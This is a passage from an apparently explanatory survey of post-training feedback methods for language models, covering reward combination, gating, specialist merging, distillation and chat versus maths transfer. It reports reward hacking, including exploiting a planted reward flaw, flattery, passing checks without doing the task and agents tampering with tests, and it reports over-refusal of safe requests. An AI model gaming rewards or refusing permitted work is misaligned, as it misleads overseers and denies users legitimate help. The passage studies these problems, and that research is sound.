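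The preference rewards probably caused most of the improvement in chat. The stage also included 1,300 steps on reasoning prompts alone, and the table doesn't isolate their effect. But the earlier stage of pure reasoning training had raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8, so more reasoning training is unlikely to explain gains this large.

The size of the improvement is less certain because DeepSeek-V3 ranked the helpfulness pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the policy was trained to score well with a judge much like the one in the test. Human votes partly ease this concern. A week after its release, R1 tied for first with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous responses, under a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

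The cold-start model scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME because it was a fresh copy of the base model trained on only a few thousand examples, rather than a continuation of R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning then recovered most of the difference. The final R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, where it scored 78.8 to R1-Zero's 88.1. Training for readable traces and better chat may have reduced reasoning ability somewhat, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

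### Which signal comes last

Tülu 3 used the signals in the opposite order, starting with fine-tuning on written examples, followed by DPO on preference pairs and then RLVR.

A developer who puts the automatic check last can keep training for as long as the results improve, because such a check usually withstands long optimisation better than a learned reward. However, a long final run on mathematics may weaken the tone and habits that preference training produced. R1 applies preference rewards last and keeps that step short, which gives the policy little time to exploit the reward model. DeepSeek-AI also kept reasoning prompts in the mixture, so a loss of accuracy would still have lowered the reward. The two projects used different base models and data, so their results can't show which order is better. R1's second stage suggests, though, that pure reasoning training need not ruin a model's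 chat behaviour.

Several recipes from 2026 train skills separately and then combine them. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), StepFun describes training expert models in areas such as mathematics, code, tool use and human preference, then training a single model on their outputs. That model then goes through reinforcement learning with both checks and preference rewards. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes starting with general reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then training twelve specialists and merging them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two specialists, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for alignment (helpfulness, safety and conversation).

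### Putting scores on one scale

A check returns 0 or 1, while a reward model's scores may run from -8 to 12 with no meaningful zero. If each prompt has only one kind of reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation largely removes this difference, and chat and mathematics prompts produce advantages of similar size. The designer then controls the balance mainly through the number of prompts of each kind. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) writes this kind of mixed training as a weighted sum of the separate objectives:

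$$J_{\mathrm{mixed}}(\theta)=\sum_i \alpha_i J_i(\theta)$$

Here $J_i$ is the average reward on task $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is that task's weight. With Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, a reward model with widely spread scores would dominate the updates unless the designer rescaled those scores.

Scale also matters when one output receives several scores. R1's language reward is the share of words in the target language, so it can't exceed 1. If the helpfulness scores for a prompt differ by 5 points, a response with a reasoning trace entirely in the wrong language could still earn the highest total.

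StepFun avoids this problem by turning preferences into a win rate. A generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference response and gives a confidence score, which a Bradley-Terry formula converts into a probability of winning. The win rate lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used alongside a pass-or-fail check. StepFun applies its length penalty to the confidence score before the conversion.

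Reflection's judge also compares each response with a fixed one, called an anchor. It chooses one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which the team maps onto a scale from 0 to 1. The alternatives worked less well. When the judge scored responses one at a time, the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the range. When the team used the judge's underlying preference values instead of its stated verdict, tiny improvements earned nearly the maximum reward. The anchor also has to be good enough that the policy doesn't beat it almost every time. Otherwise, nearly every response gets the top score and the policy has little to learn from.

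### Making style depend on correctness

Even scores on sensible scales can add up to the wrong ranking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a style judge awards between 0 and 2. A correct answer with a style score of 0.5 totals 1.5 and loses to a wrong answer with a style score of 2.0. One remedy is to count style only when the answer is correct. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, and $s$ for the style score, the gated reward is

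$$r=c\,(1+s)$$

The table applies both rules to a group of four outputs, with GRPO's advantages in brackets.

| Output | Style score | Simple sum | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plainly written | 0.5 | 1.5 (0.00) | 1.5 (+0.70) |
| Correct, well written | 1.0 | 2.0 (+0.82) | 2.0 (+1.26) |
| Wrong, polished | 2.0 | 2.0 (+0.82) | 0 (-0.98) |
| Wrong, plainly written | 0.5 | 0.5 (-1.63) | 0 (-0.98) |

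Training on the simple sum reinforces the polished wrong answer as strongly as the best correct answer and does not reinforce the plain correct one. Training with the gate reinforces both correct answers, the better-written one more strongly.

A designer could instead give style a small weight. If style added at most 0.5, every correct answer would outrank every wrong one. But when all the answers to a problem are wrong, style would decide the advantages, GRPO's division would enlarge trivial differences, and the policy would get better at presenting wrong answers. With the gate, all the rewards in such a group are zero and the policy learns nothing from it. If style scores can be negative, however, a gated correct answer with a style score of -1.5 would get -0.5 and rank below a wrong one. Putting style on a scale that starts at zero before applying the gate prevents this.

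Reflection used gates in several places. For instructions such as a word limit, a response had to pass a program's check and also satisfy a judge that it had addressed the request, because training on the program's check alone had taught the model to pass it without doing the task. For prompts with an average of about 22 constraints that no program can check, a response earned a reward of 1 only if it met every required constraint. Reflection found that this produced more fully successful responses than averaging the marks or giving partial credit.

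In the reinforcement learning system, a separate judge could also review outputs that had passed their automated checks and fail them. The team could set the system to fail any output for which the judge gave no verdict after repeated attempts, so that a technical fault could not lead to a reward. StepFun similarly scores open-ended responses zero if they contain invented citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, however well they compare with the reference.

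Verma came to favour gating after he trained a search agent on a reward with five components and the policy exploited the combined score. He then made the reward depend on correctness. He also reports that training collapsed when he used the answer score alone but not when he used several rewards, so he does not conclude that correctness alone is enough.

### Interference between objectives

Combining rewards is difficult partly because training on one task changes behaviour on others. *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026) treats interference between domains as a known problem when reinforcement learning covers many domains at once. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how specialists that start from the same model end up far ahead in their own domain but far behind in the rest.

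Reflection trained its alignment specialist partly on tasks in which a simulated customer left out necessary information, so the model had to ask for it. The model then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations too. The team added two graders to the helpfulness reward. One checked for unnecessary content, such as needless follow-up questions, and the other for withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering. Each grader produced a factor that multiplied the preference score, with weights based on how often its flags matched human labels. The unwanted questions became less common. The customer-service tasks were still useful in the mixture, because penalizing questions without them might have taught the model not to ask even when it needed to.

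Longer reasoning can also make a model less honest about what it knows. Reflection looked at factual questions on which the model abstained after brief reasoning. With longer reasoning, the model answered 41% of them wrongly. The team then trained the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, so that answering is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. After this training, the share fell to 12%. These questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning mixture, so a small component can have a large effect on a specific behavior.

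There is less direct evidence about safety. Mu and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, found that a model trained on human safety ratings refused 15% of safe requests, so safety training can reduce helpfulness. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, but those figures describe the finished model and don't show which part of its training caused the failures. *DeepSeek-R1* also raises the concern that stronger reasoning makes any harmful plan the model provides more workable. Reasoning training could therefore make a model more dangerous even if it refuses as often as before.

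Developers can sometimes predict these side effects before a long run. Reflection used an equation from population genetics, related to the one that Soubki and colleagues used to track traits. If a share $f$ of outputs shows some habit, and those outputs score $g$ standard deviations above the others in their groups, the log-odds $L$ of the habit change at a rate of

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2k\,g\,f(1-f)$$

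where $k$ depends on the training recipe. The habit spreads if $g$ is positive and dies out if it is negative. A habit in half of all outputs spreads almost three times as fast on this scale as one in a tenth of them, because $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The team estimated $f$ and $g$ from a few dozen scored groups before training and $k$ from one completed run. A version of the equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based only on the starting model's pass@k. Reflection used such forecasts to choose filters and reward changes against formulaic responses and unnecessary formatting.

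### Merging separately trained specialists

Training specialists separately lets a developer tune each reward without affecting the others, but the developer then has to combine the specialists into one model. Merging their weights directly takes the fewest resources. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that this method needs no new training data but works only for compatible models. According to *Replay, Don't Resample*, the merged model often performs worse than it could.

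StepFun uses the specialist models to generate solutions as training data. It discards solutions with faults such as mixed languages or excessive reasoning, then trains a single model to imitate the rest. StepFun describes this as more stable and efficient than combining all the skills directly through reinforcement learning. The resulting model is a better starting point for the reinforcement learning that follows.

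Reflection and the developers of Solar Open 2 use on-policy distillation. The merged model, called the student, writes its own output $o$ to a prompt $x$. At every token, training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of a specialist $T$ and reduces the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,o_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,o_{<t})\big)$$

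The student thus gets guidance on each token of its own mistakes, instead of one number at the end. In Reflection's version this stage uses no reward, so the developer doesn't have to put correctness and helpfulness on one scale. But if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward, the student will tend to learn that too.

The designer still has to choose a teacher for each prompt. Reflection sent all mathematics and coding prompts to the agentic specialist, and all conversation and safety prompts to the alignment specialist. For instruction following and long documents, it picked either specialist with equal probability for each output. Before this stage, it fine-tuned the student on both specialists' training data and on examples of their outputs, but fine-tuning alone did not bring the student up to the specialists' level.

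| Test | Agentic specialist | Alignment specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 43.4 | Not reported | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 62.2 | Not reported | 67.1 |
| AIME 2026, mathematics | 97.3 | Not reported | 96.9 |
| IFBench, instruction following | Not reported | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience, facts with a penalty for errors | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

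The merged model kept nearly all of both specialists' abilities. It lost 3 points on one software test and gained 5 on another, so these results don't suggest a general loss of coding ability. The alignment specialist, which had learned when to abstain, scored far higher than the agentic specialist on AA-Omniscience, and the merged model kept that advantage.

A merged model can still switch between its specialists' behaviours depending on what a prompt looks like. Reflection tested for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. The model reasoned about as well as before, but it sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format. It needed stronger conversational cues to show the behaviour learned from the alignment specialist. Separate tests of mathematics and chat would miss this failure, because each uses the kind of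 prompt that triggers the right specialist's behaviour.

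## Choosing a feedback method for a given training setting

The choice between these methods depends mostly on a few facts about the task, the available judges and the model. The six questions below cover those facts in a useful order. No experiment has tested the whole procedure, but experiments support many of its steps.

1. Is there a reference answer or a test? If a program can tell whether the output did what the user wanted, reward a pass, because a learned judge would add errors for the policy to exploit. If a program can check only part of the task, use it for that part. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained a Llama model against a preference reward model alone, and its score on IF-Eval fell from 56.0 to 36.4. They blame the reward model, which could not reliably tell whether a response obeyed an instruction such as avoiding commas.

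2. Can a competent judge recognise a good output faster than produce one? A reader can compare two stories in minutes, so comparisons or a rubric will work. If checking an answer takes nearly as long as working it out, hurried judges will reward whatever looks right. The developer then has to give them a reference answer, sources or more time, or fine-tune on expert answers instead.

3. Do competent judges agree? If they agree and can say why, write a rubric. If they agree but can't say why, collect comparisons. If they disagree, find out whether the cause is carelessness or taste, because more labels average out only the careless mistakes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one style and 40% another. The Bradley-Terry gap between the styles is $\log 1.5=0.41$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the best policy multiplies the odds of the majority's style by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Two styles that began equally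 common would end up at 58 to 1.

4. How often does the model already succeed? Reinforcement learning works best when the model passes some of the time. If it almost never does, start with easier problems or imitation of a stronger model. If it almost always does, find harder prompts or a finer reward. Bansal and colleagues, whose pass-or-fail reward varied within only 6.5% of groups, found that all the outputs failed in 18% of groups. If both figures describe the same data, every output passed in about three quarters of the groups, so most of the wasted computation went on prompts that were too easy.

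5. Can the model sample during training? If not, the choices are DPO on fixed pairs or fine-tuning on good outputs. A middle course is to sample once from the starting model, have a reward model label the pairs, and run DPO. Bhaskar and colleagues tried this on four models and measured the results on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses as the standard. DPO gave 26% to 35% of the improvement that GRPO gave. But PPO, which does sample during training, did about as well as DPO on two of the four, so the algorithm matters too.

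6. How much optimisation must the signal survive? Picking the best of a few samples puts little pressure on a judge, and thousands of training steps put a great deal. Bhaskar and colleagues planted a flaw in their reward model by adding half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". The share of such responses rose from 3% or less to at least 95% within 100 steps. A learned reward therefore needs short runs and a separate measure that says when to stop.

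### Reasoning before a chat response

If questions 1 to 3 lead to a preference reward model, the developer still has to decide whether the model should reason before it answers. Bhaskar and colleagues tested this with a method they call reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The policy writes a trace $z$ and then a response $y$, as in RLVR, but a preference reward model supplies the score, as in RLHF:

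$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward model sees only the response, so a trace earns nothing except by leading to a better answer.

The team first fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on 6,000 prompts with responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's reasoning is hidden, so they prompted it to write a simulated trace. They then trained with GRPO for 120 steps on about 7,500 real user requests. For every reasoning model, they trained a counterpart by ordinary RLHF, with the same prompts and reward model but no trace. They also ran both methods on base models without fine-tuning them first. The table gives the average of three chat benchmarks. One of these, WildBench, runs from -100 to 100, which is why some averages are negative.

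| Starting model | Before RL, no trace | Before RL, with trace | RLHF, no trace | RLMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | -28.4 | -28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
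| Qwen2.5-7B, base | -19.8 | -20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

Reasoning added 3 to 8 points in each of the six comparisons, while the preference reward itself added 15 to 25 points to the fine-tuned models. In the first two rows, the models with traces were already ahead before reinforcement learning, and their lead then shrank, so that advantage may come from imitating Gemini. The last two rows are cleaner evidence for RLMT because traces gave the base models no advantage before training but more than 5 points afterward.

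Prompting alone does not produce this benefit. When the team told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before responding, its average on two chat tests and a writing test fell from 39.2 to 20.7. The benefit is also limited to open-ended requests, since reasoning models did no better than their counterparts on MATH-500 after GRPO.

Language models judged the responses on all these benchmarks. In a blind human evaluation on 50 prompts, people preferred the reasoning model's response to its counterpart's 62% of the time. That agrees with the automatic results, but with so few prompts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 75%.

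The choice of reward model mattered more than the trace. The first model in the table reached only 14.8 with the weaker ArmoRM, and 39.0 with a newer version of the default reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues say a strong reward model can maintain performance on other tests, but the run with the newest reward model scored 47.7 on a general-knowledge test, down from 61.1 before reinforcement learning.

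Reasoning does not protect against reward gaming. The reasoning model exploited the planted flaw in the reward sooner. By step 70, it used "absolutely" in 96% of responses, compared with 19% for the model without a reasoning trace. With the ordinary reward, both models' responses grew by about 170 words. The model without a trace added more bullet points, while the reasoning model more often praised its own answer or ended with a question meant to keep the user talking.

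### Whether gains in mathematics carry over to chat

Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether a developer with a good answer key could skip the preference data. They trained their fine-tuned Llama reasoning model on mathematics with an answer check, on chat with the reward model, and on an equal mixture of the two.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 18.8 | 29.7 | -1.6 |
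| Mathematics only | 24.7 | 28.5 | -1.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |

Training on mathematics alone did not improve chat performance. Training on the mixture kept nearly all of the mathematical gain and most of the gain on WildBench, but less than half of the gain on AlpacaEval.

These runs changed the prompts and the reward together. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on sets of 5,000 prompts drawn from competition mathematics, questions with known answers in many subjects, or open-ended chat.

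| Prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Answer matcher | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

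Good chat performance required both the reward model and suitable prompts. Replacing the answer check with the reward model added 4 points on AlpacaEval with mathematics prompts and 13 with questions from many subjects, and switching to chat prompts added another 13. More data with answer checks was not a substitute, since an earlier model trained with the same answer matcher on 46 times as many prompts scored only 30.3. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores but also ranked chat training above training with answer checks.

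In this study, an answer check raised chat scores substantially, unlike in Bhaskar and colleagues' study. This is probably because Yin and colleagues began with a base model that had not learned to answer users, and almost any training that rewards complete answers teaches some of that. The Llama model had already learned it in fine-tuning, so it had nothing more to learn about chat from the answer check.

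Transfer in the other direction looks stronger, since chat training with a reward model nearly matched training with the answer check on MATH-500. I would not drop the answer check on that evidence. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even under random rewards, so the gain may be weak evidence that the reward model can judge mathematics. Yin and colleagues also capped outputs at 3,072 tokens and did not use long reasoning, yet training with the answer check still did better on AIME, the hardest test.

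Smaller studies also find that rewarding instruction following maintains or improves mathematics performance. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained on checklists for instruction-following prompts, with no mathematics in the data, gained 2.0 to 2.6 points on MATH-500. *VerIF* (2025) reports that training on instruction constraints did not lower general performance and improved it on some tests.

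Yin and colleagues also tested which order of training works better, a question the DeepSeek and Tülu 3 recipes left open. Arena-Hard scores ended between 78.7 and 81.6 whichever reward came last. AlpacaEval scores were higher when chat training came first, by 3 points when the other stage was mathematics and by 10 when it was checked questions from many subjects. On AIME, a mathematics test, scores were 1.5 to 2 points higher when the checked stage came first.

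### How far a reward for good conduct spreads

Developers also want models to be honest and cautious in situations that no training prompt covers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how far the effects of a small amount of suitable training spread. They defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and planning for what could go wrong, and had a language model write difficult conversations for each trait in 12 domains. In one conversation, a manager wants an urgent firmware update on 620 warehouse robots so that their lights look brighter for a visitor. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

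These conversations replaced 5% of the data in an otherwise standard reinforcement learning run. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computation, all of it on standard data. Across 53 evaluations, the trait-trained model scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

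Two further runs tested whether this was real transfer. A model whose extra 5% covered only health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations.

Another control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the trait criteria. None of ten representative evaluations improved significantly, while seven of the ten did with the trait criteria. A developer who scores sensitive prompts with an ordinary helpfulness reward should therefore not expect the same benefit.

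The training raised the refusal rate from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations, where refusing is often right, and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, where it usually isn't. Refusals don't explain all of the improvement, because the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team compared only prompts that both models had answered.

The gain in practice will probably be smaller than the headline figure. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points. The reported errors also reflect only variation between test samples, not between training runs. The trait-trained model gained 7 points on a software engineering test that has little to do with the traits, which suggests that two runs can differ for reasons other than the trait training.

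The model was also more robust to hostile prompts. When it was prompted to act as a bad medical adviser, its average health score fell from 0.455 to 0.336, while the baseline's fell from 0.395 to 0.144. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Imitating a teacher or learning by reinforcement

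A small model may solve too few problems to learn from rewards. Distillation avoids this by training the small model on a stronger model's solutions. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model, unlike their RLVR models, could solve problems that its base model could not.

The drawback is that the model forgets some of what it had learned. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy imitated correct solutions by a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and the other learned by GRPO from the answers alone.

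| Average score | Base model | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for GRPO on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0. Both methods taught the model mathematics, but imitation cut the score on ordinary tasks by more than half. The instruction-following score fell from 69.2 to 42.3. Two of the imitating model's scores on ordinary tasks were below 3%, which suggests that it often answered in the wrong format. A little general data might have prevented this.

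Results from other models are mixed. Bhaskar and colleagues tested several mathematics models on chat and writing, and a 7-billion-parameter distillation of R1 had the lowest average score, 8.2. But OpenThinker2, which also learned from a teacher's traces, scored 37.4, well above the 25.5 scored by a model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) revisits the question by varying the source and amount of the imitation data, so it is too early to treat forgetting as a fixed property of distillation.

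*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a learnability gap, in which small students learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces, so the strongest teacher is not always the best choice. On-policy distillation is another option. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), it needs the teacher's next-token probabilities, which in practice usually means an open-weight teacher.

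A reasonable plan for a small model is to train it to imitate short, correct solutions mixed with general data until it sometimes succeeds, and then switch to reinforcement learning. Experiments support each stage, but the choice of when to switch is based on practical experience.

### What each signal costs

Compute seldom decides which feedback method to use. On the same mathematics prompts, Yin and colleagues needed 2.6 hours on eight GPUs with an answer check and 3.0 hours with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Generating outputs and updating the policy take most of the compute, whatever supplies the reward. On-policy distillation takes about as much compute per update as GRPO. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports that a hybrid of the two ran faster than GRPO after the initial stage, because the student picked up its teacher's shorter reasoning.

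Label prices vary far more. At Lambert's prices, the four AI verdicts on each of DeepSeek's 66,000 helpfulness pairs would cost under $2,640 in total, while one human verdict per pair would cost at least $66,000. Expert time is even more expensive, at about $1,600 per task for the lawyers in *JudgmentBench*.

The choice also depends on whether the cost recurs. A developer pays once for an answer key or a set of comparisons and can then score any number of outputs cheaply. A rubric grader must be run on every output. Grading the 5.3 million outputs in R1-Zero's training on seven or eight criteria each, with one query per criterion, would have taken about 40 million queries.

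### Seven settings

The table applies the six questions to seven common settings. The last column shows which recommendations have experimental support and which are based on what developers do.

| Setting | Signal | Part judged | Main risk | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Answer check, with a matcher for complicated answers | Final answer | Lucky guesses and unsound working | Experiments, mostly on Qwen models |
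| Software agents | Tests that the agent cannot change, plus a reviewer that can fail a passing output | Final state of the code | Tampering with the tests or scorer | Experiments on the risk; practice for the reviewer |
| Everyday chat | Preference reward model, in a short online run | Final response | Length, flattery and a uniform style | Experiments on small models |
| Medical advice | Rubric built from reference answers, with essential criteria as gates | Final response | Thorough answers that get the main decision wrong | Experiments with mixed results |
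| Creative writing | Comparisons between samples, one criterion at a time | Final response | Stories that all suit the same taste | One experiment on a small model |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Rules for each type of request, plus a helpfulness reward | Final response, not the trace | Refusing harmless requests | One direct comparison; experiments on leaving out the trace |
| Small team, no online RL | DPO on labelled pairs, or imitation of checked solutions | Whole response | Outdated pairs; forgetting other skills | Experiments |

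For mathematics, the first question determines which judge to use, and what remains is choosing problems of the right difficulty. Software also has tests, but an agent may be able to tamper with them. Experiments support restricting the agent's access. Reflection's reviewing judge comes from a description of a production system, which includes no comparison run without the judge.

In chat, readers can recognise a good answer but disagree about style, which suggests asking them to compare answers. The developer should train on real requests and add programs that check whether answers follow explicit instructions. Readers' tastes differ even more in creative writing. One study used comparisons to improve a small model's stories, but it did not measure whether the stories became more alike.

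The recommendation for medical advice is the least certain. Patients can't judge the answers and physicians are slow and expensive, so a rubric is the practical choice. But in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, even with the best gated rubric, the trained model scored well below the starting model on the main decision. Until someone shows that rubric training can avoid this, a developer should compare every checkpoint with the starting model on physicians' criteria not used in training, and keep the starting model if it does better.

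For refusals, the grading criteria come from the company's policy. The training data needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would score well. Deliberative alignment can teach the model to reason about the company's policy before reinforcement learning, while keeping its reasoning traces hidden from the grader.

A small team should first check whether online training is out of reach. Yin and colleagues' runs on the 4-billion-parameter model each took 20 to 27 GPU-hours, and 1,000 chat prompts were enough to raise AlpacaEval from 4.3 to 34.8. If that takes too much compute, the team can sample one batch of responses, several per prompt, label them with a public reward model and train with DPO. For reasoning tasks, it can instead fine-tune on a teacher model's solutions that pass a check, mixing in enough general data to keep the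 model usable for other tasks.
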